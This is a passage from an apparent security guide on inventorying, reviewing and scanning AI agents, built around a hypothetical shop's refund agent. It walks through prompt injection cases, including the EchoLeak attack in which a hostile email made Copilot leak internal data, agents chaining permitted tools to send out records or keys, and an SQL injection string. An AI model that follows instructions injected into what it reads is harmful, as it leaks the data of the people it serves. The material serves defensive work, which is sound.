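The overlap between sources gives a rough estimate of how many agents are still missing. Suppose the code search finds 40 agents, the network logs show 50, and 20 appear in both. The logs then include half of the agents found by the code search. If they include half of all agents, the total is about 100. The two sources together found 70, so about 30 are missing. This estimate assumes that an agent's chance of appearing in one source doesn't depend on whether it appears in the other. That is doubtful here because a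 low-code agent in a supplier's cloud appears in neither, so the real total is probably above 100.

A stricter method is to make registration a condition of access. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), from the Australian government's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and partner agencies, takes this approach. According to a summary on the blog jcmunera.pages.dev, it recommends that organisations keep a registry of authorised agents, regularly compare it with the agents actually running, and deny access to any agent not listed. Owners of forgotten agents would soon come forward when their agents stopped working, but customers might complain too. A company with many unknown agents would therefore do better to log unregistered access for a few weeks before blocking it. An agent that uses an employee's login would still get past the registry check.

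### What the three kinds of bill of materials record

Finding an agent gives the team a name and perhaps a credential. To judge what an attacker could do with the agent, the team also needs a list of its parts.

For ordinary software, that list is the SBOM. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partners abroad, calls for each component's name, producer, version, licence and dependencies, along with a hash, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. The list should be complete enough for a reader to conclude that the software is unaffected by a flaw in any package not on it. CISA expects a new SBOM for each build or release. When an agent gains a tool through an MCP server, there is no new build or release, so its SBOM stays the same.

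An AI bill of materials, or AI-BOM, adds the model and its origins. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary guidelines for one in May, under the name "SBOM for AI". They cover the model's version, training methods and known limitations; the source and sensitivity of the datasets; and the system's data flows, tools and security controls. The guidelines have no separate elements for an agent's memory, its credentials or the actions that need approval. The group considered an element for how much autonomy a system has, and recognised that it could help in assessing the damage from a compromise. It left the element out, partly because countries may deal with autonomy differently.

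An agent bill of materials records those missing parts and how they connect. OWASP's *Inspect with AgBOM* describes one covering models, tools, MCP servers, memory and knowledge sources. It calls for an update whenever one of these is added or removed, or its capabilities change, which suits agents better than updating only at each release. The format is unfinished. OWASP plans to extend three existing SBOM standards, but only one extension has reached a working draft. Chu has released a separate schema with a tool to validate entries, so companies that start now may have to convert their records later.

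Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, propose a format that concentrates on what an agent has the authority to do. It links to the SBOM and AI-BOM instead of copying them, and adds fields for ownership, credentials, approvals and logs. An entry for the refund agent along these lines might be:

| Field | Refund agent | Where else it would appear |
|---|---|---|
| Owner and purpose | Head of customer service; refunds for damaged or missing goods | AI-BOM, for the purpose only |
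| Packages | Link to the SBOM | SBOM |
| Model | Supplier's hosted model, September 2026 version | AI-BOM |
| Prompt | Version 14 and its hash; two engineers can edit it | Nowhere |
| Tools | Order lookup, through an MCP server; refund; email to any address | AI-BOM, perhaps by name only |
| Credential scope | Read every order; issue refunds; read and send from the refunds mailbox | Nowhere |
| Memory | Notes on each customer, kept for 90 days; no review before saving | Nowhere |
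| Approval rules | None up to £100; a member of staff approves larger refunds | Nowhere |
| Logs | Every tool call and approval, kept for 12 months | Nowhere |
| Last checked | 20 November 2026, against the server's current tool list | Nowhere |

Together, the rows for tools and credentials show that the agent can look up any order and send email to any address, so a successful prompt injection could send customer records out of the company.

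The entry should not contain the keys themselves, and a hash of the prompt is enough to show that somebody has edited it. Some fields will be hard to fill in for an agent inside a supplier's product. Dutta and Moharir allow the value "unknown", which is better than a blank because "credential scope: unknown" shows the shop what to ask its supplier.

### How well AgentRiskBOM performed

Dutta and Moharir tested their format on 13 open-source agents, including the coding agent Aider and the general-purpose agent AutoGPT, and wrote a valid record for each. For each type of agent, the records were more than 75% complete on average across the groups of fields, though optional groups that didn't apply to that type were less complete. The records also showed a shortage of the evidence investigators would need to reconstruct an incident. Coding agents scored highest on this measure, with an average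 of only 34.6 out of 100.

The headline comparison is less persuasive. Dutta and Moharir drew up 16 capability dimensions and gave each kind of bill of materials one point for full coverage of a dimension and half a point for partial coverage. AgentRiskBOM scored 14, against 1.0 for an SBOM and 1.5 for an AI-BOM. But they chose the dimensions themselves, and 13 of the 16 concern agents, such as approval rules and credential scope. AgentRiskBOM got full marks on all 13, while the older formats got zero. One dimension is whether the format produces a "forensic readiness score", a feature of AgentRiskBOM's own software. The SBOM would have come out far ahead if the dimensions had been about licences and package versions.

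The AI-BOM scores may also be too low for the newest version. Dutta and Moharir scored AI-BOMs zero for tools and security controls, but the G7 guidelines have places for some of this information. The comparison does show that the older formats were not designed to record an agent's authority, and reading the formats confirms this.

Dutta and Moharir also tested whether their software could detect changes. They randomly altered each of the 13 records in up to three ways, such as adding a tool, widening a permission or removing an approval rule. The software compared the old and new versions and correctly identified all 33 alterations.

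This test compares records, and one would hope for a perfect result because every change was in the record before the software looked for it. If the operator of the order server adds an export tool and nobody updates the refund agent's entry, the old and new entries will be identical and the software will find no change. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that the format depends on accurate declarations. It is most useful in the release process, where an automatic check could stop an engineer from removing the £100 limit without a review, provided that the entry comes from the agent's real configuration.

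### Generating the list from code

Software that builds the list directly from an agent's code relies less on people declaring things correctly. Wang and colleagues compared their own generator, AgentFlow, with three others on 100 Python projects, 20 from each of five frameworks. They looked at the links between parts as well as the parts. A list that contains two agents and a refund tool is of limited use if it doesn't show which agent can issue refunds.

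AgentFlow, which builds a graph of how an agent's parts depend on each other, analysed 98 of the projects and found 2,295 parts and 1,008 links, 403 of which connected an agent to a tool or similar capability. The other three generators found no links of that kind. Cisco's found 22 links, 20 of them between an agent and its model. Drako's identified 141 agents and 194 capabilities but did not connect them, although Wang and colleagues' results also list 107 relationships of other kinds for it. Trusera's produced the longest list, with 3,615 entries, but it was the least useful for this purpose because most entries were models and software packages and none were agents or tools.

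These are counts, so they don't show what share of the real links AgentFlow found or how many of its 1,008 were wrong. AgentFlow deliberately includes every connection the code permits, whether or not the agent ever uses it. That is reasonable for an inventory, since an attacker may use connections the agent normally doesn't. Wang and colleagues also designed AgentFlow around these links, while the other generators had broader or different aims. Still, the difference between 403 and zero is too large for these factors to explain.

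The bigger limitation is that AgentFlow supports only Python code and five frameworks, which excludes low-code agents and finished products such as Claude Code. It could link the refund agent to its order lookup tool if the shop's engineers had built both in a supported framework. But the code wouldn't show that the database credential gives access to every order, because that permission is recorded in the database. A team should therefore generate what it can from code, take permissions from the systems that grant them, and ask people only for what no system records, such as the agent's purpose.

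### Whether to finish the inventory first

All this takes time, and people disagree over whether a company should do it before anything else. IT Brief Australia's opinion piece argues that "without a complete inventory, governance is guesswork". Omissions are dangerous because an unlisted agent is also untested and unrestricted. Help Net Security's January opinion piece similarly calls for continuous discovery, arguing that it is already too late when a team first learns of an agent through an incident.

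Nandakumara of Illumio disagrees. He says companies "don't need to start with a complete inventory", because an agent is a new identity with broad credentials and no defined role, which is a familiar problem. He advises starting with the agent that can reach the most sensitive data, writing down the three or four things it needs to do, and restricting it to those. He thinks enforcing one such boundary this quarter achieves more than a perfect policy next year.

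Some of this advice serves the commercial interests of the vendors giving it. Illumio sells software that enforces boundaries, while Token Security and Zenity, which paid for the surveys about unknown agents, sell discovery tools. Their advice isn't necessarily wrong, but a company can expect each vendor to recommend its own product as the first step.

Nandakumara has the better argument about timing. A complete inventory may never exist, since new agents appear while the team is still listing the old ones, and the refund agent can keep emailing customer records during the search. But to follow his advice and choose the agent with the most dangerous access, a company first has to know which agents have access, and the most dangerous may be one it has never heard of.

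Starting the search from the data closes much of that gap. The shop could pick its order database and payment service and list every credential that works on either. Suppose it finds 14. Eleven belong to ordinary applications, one to the refund agent, and one to a marketing agent that nobody in AppSec knew about. Nobody can explain the last one. The shop can restrict the two agents within days and suspend the unexplained credential after a short warning. It then has a complete list of credentials for the systems that matter most and can extend the search to laptops and less sensitive platforms. It should check for agents using employees' logins early in that second stage, because the credential list will have missed them.

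### Signs of a stale inventory

An inventory begins to go out of date as soon as the team finishes it. The clearest evidence is a mismatch between the inventory and what is running. If the refund agent's log shows a call to a tool that isn't in its entry, the entry is wrong. A working credential that matches no entry suggests that the inventory is missing an agent. An entry whose agent has not run for three months suggests that people have stopped using the agent, though its credentials may still work.

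Abandoned agents are probably widespread. In the Alliance's survey for Token Security, only 21% of respondents had a formal process for retiring agents, and 19% were highly confident that they retired agents fully. Monitoring was largely periodic at 59% of organisations, so an inventory entry can become wrong between checks.

The inventory's history can reveal gaps. If the shop's bill for model use has doubled since spring but the number of listed agents hasn't changed, either the existing agents are using models much more or the list is missing some. The list may also be incomplete if every "last checked" date falls in the week before an audit. A team can also record how it learned about each new agent. If it learned about most of them through incidents, invoices or chance conversations, its discovery process isn't working.

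The team can check its inventory with two small tests. First, it can compare ten random entries with the agents' current tools and permissions to find outdated entries, then check whether ten active credentials have entries to find missing ones. Second, it can ask a colleague in another department to build a harmless agent on a low-code platform without telling the people who maintain the inventory. The number of days before that agent appears on the list is a fair estimate of how long a real one could run unnoticed.

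## Reviewing an agent's design and its later changes

The refund agent's inventory entry shows that it can read every order in the shop and send email to any address. Reviewers should assess whether it needs to do either in a design review, ideally before anyone has built the agent.

Engineers usually review a design by threat modelling. They draw the application's parts and the data that flows between them, then mark the trust boundaries, where data arrives from a less trusted source, and ask what could go wrong at each one. Suppose the shop handled refunds through an ordinary web form. The main boundary would lie between the customer's browser and the shop's server. A customer might enter a stranger's order number, so the server would check that the order belongs to their account. They might also alter the amount, so the server would take the price from its own database. With those checks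 in place, the form would work the same way however customers described the kettle.

### What an agent adds to the drawing

A drawing of the refund agent has many of the same parts, but the customer's words now go to a model that chooses the next step, so those words can redirect the agent. The agent's memory can also bring them back into the prompt weeks later. A reviewer should mark every arrow that carries text an outsider could have written and follow that text to each model that reads it. The reviewer should also mark the order record if couriers can type delivery notes into it.

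An agent can also combine permitted actions into a harmful sequence. The refund agent could email a stranger's order details to an attacker using only its permissions to look up orders and send email, and a reviewer who checked each tool separately would approve both. The Cloud Security Alliance says that an agentic system's behaviour emerges from how its components interact, so no single component's specification fully predicts it.

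Checking every combination of tools quickly becomes impractical. Three tools give nine ordered pairs, counting a tool used twice in a row, but thirty tools give 900, and an attack may need more than two steps. It is easier for the shop to list the outcomes it most wants to avoid, such as a leak of customers' addresses or a run of false refunds, and then ask which tools could together produce each one.

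### OWASP's ten risks for agents

A list of known risks helps reviewers who have never modelled an agent. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, published in December 2025, drew on more than 100 contributors (OWASP, 2025) and links most of its ten risks to a known incident or attack (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). The table groups the risks by how far existing AppSec practice deals with each.

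| Existing practice | Risk | What the team has and lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Covers it | Unexpected code execution | Isolation works on unsafe code whoever wrote it |
| Covers it | Insecure communication between agents | Services already authenticate each other and encrypt messages |
| Covers it partly | Tool misuse | Input checks on each tool, but none on whether a permitted call makes sense |
| Covers it partly | Identity and privilege abuse | Access control, but agents often inherit a person's login |
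| Covers it partly | Supply chain vulnerabilities | Package scanning, which misses hostile tool descriptions and tools that load at runtime |
| Covers it partly | Cascading failures | Timeouts and limits for crashes, but a false answer that looks normal won't trigger them |
| Lacks a method | Goal hijack | No reliable way to stop text from redirecting a model |
| Lacks a method | Memory and context poisoning | No reliable way to make a saved note harmless |
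| Lacks a method | Exploitation of people's trust in agents | No standard check on whether an agent could talk somebody into a bad approval |
| Lacks a method | Rogue agents | Threat modelling usually starts from an attacker, and there may not be one |

Some of these placements are debatable. Memory poisoning resembles stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker leaves code on a web page and other visitors' browsers run it. Web developers have a good fix, which is to convert the text so that browsers display it without running it. That fix isn't available for memory poisoning, because a model has to interpret a note to use it. Secure communication also has limits, because a message from the courier's agent can be authentic and still contain a hostile instruction.

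The ten risks overlap a good deal. OWASP ties prompt injection to six of them, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026). A team that works down the list in order will keep returning to prompt injection, so it may as well start there.

Zuplo's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* is more optimistic about existing tools. It argues that teams can mitigate at least half of the risks at an API gateway, a checkpoint for calls between programs. Zuplo sells gateways, but the argument has some merit. A gateway can block a call to a forbidden tool or the twentieth refund in an hour, though it cannot verify the reason for a refund, such as a customer's claim that a kettle arrived cracked.

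### Why excessive agency rose in the rankings

OWASP also publishes a Top 10 for applications that use language models, whether or not they are agents. In the August 2026 edition, excessive agency rose from sixth place to third. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) attributes this risk mainly to excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy. The refund agent arguably has all three, since it can email any address, read every order and pay out £100 without anyone's approval.

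Steve Wilson, who founded the list and works for the security company Exabeam, links the change in priorities to a shift from models that generate content to agents that act. This is plausible, because more applications now have tools for an attacker to misuse. The ranking method also changed. *The hardest AI security problems* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this was the first edition to give weight to recorded incidents. The 6,639 incidents counted for a quarter of the ranking, and practitioners' views for the rest. OWASP (2026) quotes Michael Bargury of the security vendor Zenity as saying that experts and incident data agree most clearly on excessive agency.

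The new ranking is weak evidence that harm from excessive agency has grown, because it is still based mostly on opinion. Unbounded consumption, which includes running up huge bills for model use, climbed further, from tenth to sixth. Prompt injection stayed first, though it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer clean exploits reach public databases. That may be true, but one could use the same argument to justify a high rank for almost any risk with few recorded incidents.

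OWASP and David C of the National Cyber Security Centre both advise designers to limit what a successful prompt injection can do. Reducing an agent's excessive agency does this, so it matters in a design review.

OWASP's current guide for builders, *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, covers both single-agent and multi-agent systems. It addresses developers and security architects as well as defenders, so it suits a review that starts before any code is written. Constantin reports specific advice from Wilson that the shop could apply. Wilson recommends read-only tools instead of general connectors, and requests that run with the user's own limited access. He also recommends a checkpoint between the model and anything it controls, and human approval for actions that are hard to reverse.

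### The refund agent under review

Reviewers can quickly test a design by checking whether the agent reads untrusted text, can reach private data and can communicate with the outside world. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", because one injected prompt can make such an agent find private data and send it out. Help Net Security describes Meta's Agents Rule of Two, which allows an agent to have any two of these properties without human approval but requires approval if it has all three.

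The refund agent has all three, so the shop must remove one or add an approval step. If the shop receives 150 refund emails each working day and staff take four minutes to handle each by hand, the agent saves about 200 hours a month.

To remove the untrusted text, the shop could replace emails with a form where customers pick the item and the problem from menus. Ordinary code could then handle most claims without a model. If a quarter of customers had a problem that wasn't on the menu, staff would handle those claims and the shop would lose about 50 of its 200 hours. The shop would also have to keep couriers' delivery notes out of the prompt.

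The agent has to see the order to judge a claim, so the shop can't realistically remove all private data, but it can get close. The surrounding code could identify the customer from a verified account and let the lookup return only that customer's orders, without the address. An attacker could then get little data besides their own. This might take the engineers a week, and staff would have to handle claims from people who received a faulty kettle as a gift, because the order is in somebody else's name.

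Without the ability to act, the agent could only draft replies and recommend refunds for staff to carry out. If that took two minutes a claim, the shop would lose half of the time it saves. An approval step would take less staff time because the agent prepares the refund and a person only has to click. At one minute each, approvals would take 50 hours a month.

Approval becomes less reliable with repetition. Someone who has approved a hundred honest claims will probably approve the next one too, especially if the agent explains it confidently. Sotiropoulos and colleagues list this danger as the exploitation of people's trust. The approval screen should therefore show the amount and recipient from the tool request itself, because an attacker may have influenced the model's summary. Approval also scales badly. IBM, which sells AI governance software, argues that control can't depend on approval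 gates when agents make thousands of decisions a day. Approving 3,000 refunds a day at one minute each would take 50 hours of staff time daily.

Removing a capability works even when nobody is paying attention. For this agent, the best choice is probably to restrict the lookup, allow replies only to the address on the order, and require staff approval only for unusual refunds. If the shop required approval for refunds above £40, or for a second refund to the same account within a month, staff might review 15 cases a day and spend five hours a month on them.

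The three-part test would not have led the shop to that last measure, because the test concerns data theft and false refunds don't require any private data. With the lookup restricted, the agent could more or less pass the Rule of Two and still pay out twenty refunds to one hostile customer. A review therefore needs to consider the risk of losing money separately from the risk of data theft.

### EchoLeak

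A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows that even a large company can miss this combination. Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security, which sold protection for AI applications, reported the flaw, which they named EchoLeak. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives their account. An outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for the model. When the employee later asked Copilot about something else, Copilot could retrieve that email along with internal documents, follow the instructions and leak sensitive data to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything.

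Microsoft told Goldman that it had fixed the Copilot flaw and that no customers were affected (*New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, 2025). Microsoft still rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026). Willison (2025) immediately recognised the flaw as an example of the lethal trifecta.

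The design decision most worth questioning was to let email from outside the company into the same prompt as confidential documents by default. Ravia argues that an outside email should not be able to relate to privileged internal data at all. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that the basic flaw was using trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process". Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, propose that such assistants use internal sources by default and include outside material only when the user asks for it. The drawback is that an employee who asked when a delivery was due would get no help from the supplier's email unless they remembered to include outside mail. The proposal is sensible but untested, since Reddy and Gujral worked from public information and ran no experiments.

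A reviewer could also have asked how data might leave. The program that displayed Copilot's answers could load content from elsewhere automatically, which was enough to send data to an attacker. Someone checking only Copilot's tools would have seen no way for it to communicate with an attacker, because it could not send emails on its own. The shop should ask how data might leave through any screen where staff read the refund agent's output.

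A review might not have caught this. Microsoft clearly knew about prompt injection, because it had built a filter for it. It also removed outside links from answers and restricted where the display could load content from, but the researchers got past all of these defences. A reviewer using a checklist might have found nothing missing, while one who assumed that the filter would fail would have had to ask what a hostile email could reach. Microsoft may have asked that and decided that the feature was worth the risk.

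Fully fixing the released design took about five months, including an attempt in April that proved incomplete. Gruss said this was partly because it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. Meanwhile, as far as Ravia's team knew, no administrator's setting would have prevented the attack, so customers reviewing Copilot themselves could only have decided which data to let it reach. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a similar flaw, Shadowleak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user connected it to Gmail. The data left from the supplier's servers, so the customer's own monitoring might not have recorded the leak.

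### Which changes need another review

Even a good review covers only the version of the agent that was reviewed. Help Net Security describes how the publisher of postmark-mcp, a package that connects agents to an email service, released fifteen clean versions before adding a line that leaked data. A reviewer would have been right to approve the first version, but that approval would not have protected anyone from the sixteenth.

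Any significant change to an agent's model, prompt, tools, data sources, permissions or memory settings should trigger a new review. Reddy and Gujral advise treating each new data source or feature as a new attack surface. However, holding a meeting for every change would be unworkable. Of 53 agent projects that OWASP tracks, seven publish updates at least daily. The fastest averaged one every eight hours, so a weekly meeting would have to cover 21 new versions of that project alone.

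A tiered rule can keep small changes moving. For the refund agent, it might look like this:

| Change | Goes ahead after automatic tests | One reviewer answers within a working day | Full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Minor update from the same supplier | New model from the same supplier | New supplier |
| Prompt | Tone or spelling | Rules on which refunds to grant | A new purpose, such as cancelling orders |
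| Tool | Removing a tool | Reading data the agent can already reach | Paying, sending, deleting or running code |
| Data source | Corrections to the shop's help pages | A new source that only staff can edit | Any source that outsiders can write to |
| Permission | Narrower access | More details of the same customer's order | Other customers' data, or a higher refund limit |
| Memory | Keeping notes for less time | Keeping notes for longer | Using one customer's notes for another |

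A change needs a full review if it gives outsiders a new way to put text in front of the model, or gives the agent substantially more data or power. A change that only removes something can usually go ahead at once, unless it removes a safeguard, such as the order check. Prompt edits are the hardest to sort because a few words can change the agent's behaviour a great deal, so a second person should read even a tone edit before it goes live.

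Small changes can also add up. In March the shop might let the agent read attachments, and in May it might extend the agent's memory to a year. Each change may look reasonable, but together they let a hostile attachment influence the agent for up to a year. A full review every six months, or after ten smaller changes if that comes sooner, would give somebody a chance to notice the combined effect.

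Some changes happen without anyone in the organisation proposing them, for example when the operator of an MCP server adds a tool. The team can detect many of these by comparing inventory records, then apply the same table to them. The agent should not have access to the new tool until the review is complete.

### The cost of slow approval

The main argument for tiers is that people avoid a process that takes too long. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) reports on interviews that Amazon Web Services (AWS) held with 154 executives at 128 organisations. Some of these organisations applied reviews designed for six-month IT programmes to work that takes days. If a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking, and AWS describes the policy as "pushing it underground". Those teams may then be running agents that AppSec has never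 reviewed and may not know about.

AWS sells the computing services that many agents run on, so it benefits when companies approve agents faster. The interviews were confidential, and "a number of" organisations could mean five or fifty. The interviews are good evidence of how delay leads people to avoid review, but not of how often this happens.

A team that can review four agents a week but receives five requests a week will have a backlog of 26 after six months, so a new request will wait more than six weeks. If two of the five requests are small changes that need only automated tests, the team has just three to review each week and no backlog forms.

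Some organisations also sort projects before the first review. The Brazilian bank Bradesco uses a classification tree based on whether a project involves personal data, whether it runs live or in batches, and whether a person must stay in the loop. Each combination of answers determines a risk level and a set of controls. Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Introduces Agentic AI Security Maturity Framework* (2026) describes a different method that compares six kinds of deployment with four levels of governance. An agent that business staff build on a low-code platform belongs to a different category from one that engineers write.

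OWASP's categories help show whether a company is ready for a type of agent but are a poor guide to how much review a particular agent needs. The refund agent can pay out £100 whether engineers or the head of customer service built it. Bradesco's questions are a better guide, though the shop should also ask whether outsiders can write text that the agent reads and what the agent can do without approval.

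AWS also suggests requiring human approval for an agent's actions at first and giving it more freedom as it proves reliable, like "probation for a new hire". The shop could approve the refund agent quickly as a drafting tool, then review it again before letting it pay anyone. However, its record during probation would mostly concern honest customers, so a thousand correct refunds would show that it can handle ordinary requests but would be little evidence of how it would respond to an attacker.

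### When fast review becomes a formality

In a busy company, a one-day deadline is likely to encourage reviewers to approve whatever they receive. Tiers are also likely to encourage teams to understate their changes. For example, a team might describe a new power to cancel orders as "updated wording" on the form.

A slow review process doesn't necessarily avoid mistakes, because a request can wait for 30 days and then get 20 minutes of attention. The AppSec team should therefore record waiting time and reviewing time separately, and try to reduce only the waiting. Where possible, software should assign the review tier by comparing the old and new configurations, so that the tier doesn't depend on how the team making the change describes it.

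The AppSec team can also check the fast routes directly, for example by taking one in ten of the changes that skipped a full review and fully reviewing them afterwards. If several needed a full review from the start, the tiers are too loose. A colleague could submit a change with a deliberate flaw, such as an "order lookup" tool that can also send email, and see whether the reviewer notices. Fifty approvals in a row without a question are another warning sign, as are threat models for two very different agents that are identical except for the name.

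Signs that review is too slow mostly appear outside the review process. If the security team keeps finding agents that never went through review, it should ask the people who built them why. They may not have known that review was required, or they may have heard how long the last team waited for it.

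## Scanning agent code and configuration

A design review relies on people's account of what an agent does, which may differ from what the code does. Static analysis examines the code and configuration directly, and many scanners are fast enough to run on every change. They are still good at finding ordinary flaws in an agent's code, but much weaker at showing whether an outsider's text could make the agent misuse its tools, because that depends on how the model responds as well as on the code.

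### Taint analysis on a web form

Scanners find many serious flaws through taint analysis, which checks whether untrusted input can reach a dangerous operation. Suppose the shop's website has a form for looking up an order, and its code pastes whatever the customer types between two quotation marks in a database query. A customer who types `A102` sees that order. In an SQL injection attack, someone types `A102' OR '1'='1`, which closes the quotation mark early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns every order in the shop.

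To find the flaw, a scanner starts at the source of the untrusted text, the form field. It follows the text into a variable, then into the query, and finally to the dangerous operation, the database call. The scanner reports this path unless it finds a sanitiser along the way, which is a step that makes the input safe for that particular operation. GitHub's *Database query built from user-controlled sources* recommends query parameters, which give the order number to the database separately from the command. The database then looks for an order whose number is the entire string `A102' OR '1'='1` and finds nothing.

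If every path from the form to the database uses query parameters, no input can cause SQL injection there, so the scan doesn't depend on what customers type. A clean result is therefore strong evidence, provided the scanner found every path.

### Tools that no line of code calls

Agent frameworks make the paths harder to find. In ordinary code, the function that reads the form calls the function that queries the database, and a scanner can follow the call. An engineer who builds the refund agent on a framework writes a refund function and adds its name to the agent's list of tools, but none of the shop's code calls it. The framework describes the function to the model and runs it when the model's output requests it. A scanner that doesn't support the framework finds no path from the email that goes into the model to the refund function, which appears unused.

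One apparent remedy, treating all of a model's output as untrusted if untrusted text goes in, made results worse in one test. Santra, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *ACaM*, tried it with Pysa, a taint analyser for Python, on agents in which they had planted data leaks. Pysa's average score for reconstructing the leaks fell from 0.342 out of 1 to 0.225, which they attribute to the noise that such a crude approximation adds.

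Scanners also need to check more places where text can do damage. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) points out that taint analyses for JavaScript and TypeScript usually trace data from web requests into databases, shell commands and web pages. In an agent, hostile text can also do damage if it reaches a prompt template, the function that saves memories or the code that dispatches tool calls.

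Scanner developers can fix most of this by teaching their tools about each framework, although they have to keep up as the frameworks change.

### Prompts have no query parameters

Even a scanner that finds every path has to distinguish safe paths from unsafe ones. For a database query, it can check for query parameters. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explained in December 2025 that prompts have no equivalent, because a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Nothing in that process marks any of the text as data rather than instructions.

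David C describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. Developers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that with a language model they can only make the trick less likely and less harmful. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests it may be a poor use for a language model.

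Several techniques make injection harder. For example, developers can tag outside text, and model suppliers can train models to prioritise the developer's instructions. David C accepts that such measures help but is wary of filters that block known phrases, because attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways. None of these techniques justifies dropping a path from a scanner's report. Even if the shop wraps every email in tags, an email can still influence a refund, and the code doesn't show how often the tags will work.

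Text from a fixed list is an exception. If customers choose "damaged" or "missing" from a menu and the code rejects everything else, an attacker can't put their own instruction into the prompt. GitHub's *System prompt injection*, which documents a check in the company's CodeQL scanner, recommends such a list where user input has to influence the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. It also accepts a weaker fix, moving the user's text out of the system prompt and into a message labelled as coming from the user. This is worth doing, but the label doesn't create the boundary that David C says is missing. The refund agent's emails would probably carry that label already, so the check wouldn't flag the agent.

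In his article a year ago, David C said only that a complete fix may never exist. Official advice since then has still treated agents as a risk to manage. In May 2026, ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies issued guidance to help organisations assess and reduce the risks of agents. The UK accountancy body ICAEW reports in *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them* that the NCSC has since published a further article on managing the cyber risk of agentic AI. Santra and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that a prompt has no boundary between data and instructions, so indirect injection "remains open by construction". Someone may still find a fix, but a team choosing a scanner today should assume that there isn't one.

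David C notes that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare, thanks to better defaults and methods. Scanners could help because every flaw they reported had a standard repair. There is no standard repair when a scanner finds that an email can reach the refund tool, so the shop has to limit the tool instead.

### How general scanners compare with Agent Audit

Scanners designed for agents can find flaws that general ones miss. In *AGENT AUDIT*, Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026) tested their own scanner, Agent Audit, in March 2026 on 22 samples of agent code and configuration containing 42 known flaws. It found 40 and raised six false alarms. Semgrep, which searches code in more than 30 languages for risky patterns, found 10, and Bandit, a similar tool for Python, found 11. Neither raised a false alarm.

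Much of the gap comes from flaws that Semgrep and Bandit barely look for. Ten of the flaws were in MCP configuration, which both tools treat as plain data, and Semgrep found none of them. Twelve were exposed credentials, and Semgrep found one. If those two groups don't overlap, Semgrep found nine of the other 20 flaws, a much better rate. Many companies also run a separate scanner for credentials, so their existing tools would probably do better than Semgrep alone. The remaining flaws include some specific to agents, such as code that inserts a user's text into the system prompt.

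Zhang and colleagues built both the scanner and the benchmark, so the types of flaw they had in mind when writing the rules probably also influenced their choice of samples. Some samples have an independent origin, such as one that reproduces a published vulnerability in the agent framework LangChain, where a calculator tool would run any code it received. But the benchmark has only 22 samples, so a different set could easily change the scores.

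Bandit's figures also contain a mistake or an unexplained omission. Zhang and colleagues report 11 flaws found and 26 missed, which adds up to 37 instead of 42. Their recall figure for Bandit, 29.7%, is 11 out of 37, but out of 42 it would be 26.2%. Even if Bandit had found all five unaccounted-for flaws, it would have 16 against Agent Audit's 40, so the ranking would not change.

General scanners are also gaining checks for prompt injection. In February, GitHub's *CodeQL 2.24.1 improves Maven private registry support and improves query accuracy* (2026) announced an experimental check for prompt injection in Python. In July, GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.0 adds Kotlin 2.4.0 support and AI prompt injection detection* (2026) announced the system prompt check for JavaScript and TypeScript. Zhang and colleagues did not test CodeQL.

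Santra and colleagues found a similar gap with a different test. They planted leaks in working agents, in which a secret such as an access key passes through one or more tools to an external service. In one example they give, a news tool stores its access key in memory shared with other tools, and a second tool uploads the contents of that memory to save the user's preferences. Each tool looks harmless alone, but together they send the key to a service that doesn't need it.

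They scored each scanner on seven facts about each leak, including which secret escaped, where it left and the sequence of functions in between. Semgrep averaged 0.265, or just under two of the seven facts. Their own tool, ACaM, averaged 0.980, and a language model that simply read the code averaged 0.903. The language model usually identified the secret and where it left, but got the sequence of functions wrong or incomplete 40% of the time, compared with 7% for ACaM.

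Santra and colleagues also designed their own test, and all 14 agents in this part of it contained a planted leak. The scores therefore measure how well each tool can describe a leak, but not how often it would report one in a clean agent. A team without a specialist scanner could still reasonably ask a coding model to look for such leaks, then trace the sequence by hand.

### AgentFlow's route from a web search to an email

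AgentFlow, Wang and colleagues' tool that can also list an agent's parts, fills in the missing paths by adding the connections that frameworks create. Their example is a short program with two agents. The research agent can search the web. The operations agent can send email through an MCP server, and a setting requires approval for every message. The research agent can hand work to the operations agent, and both agents can use the program's memory. A user asks the program to search for recent updates and notify Alice.

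AgentFlow first looks for the expressions that each framework uses to declare agents, tools and handovers. It recognises 143 of these across five frameworks. It then traces every name back to its definition. For example, the operations agent's tool list contains only the name `send_email`, but the tool's definition earlier in the program includes the approval setting.

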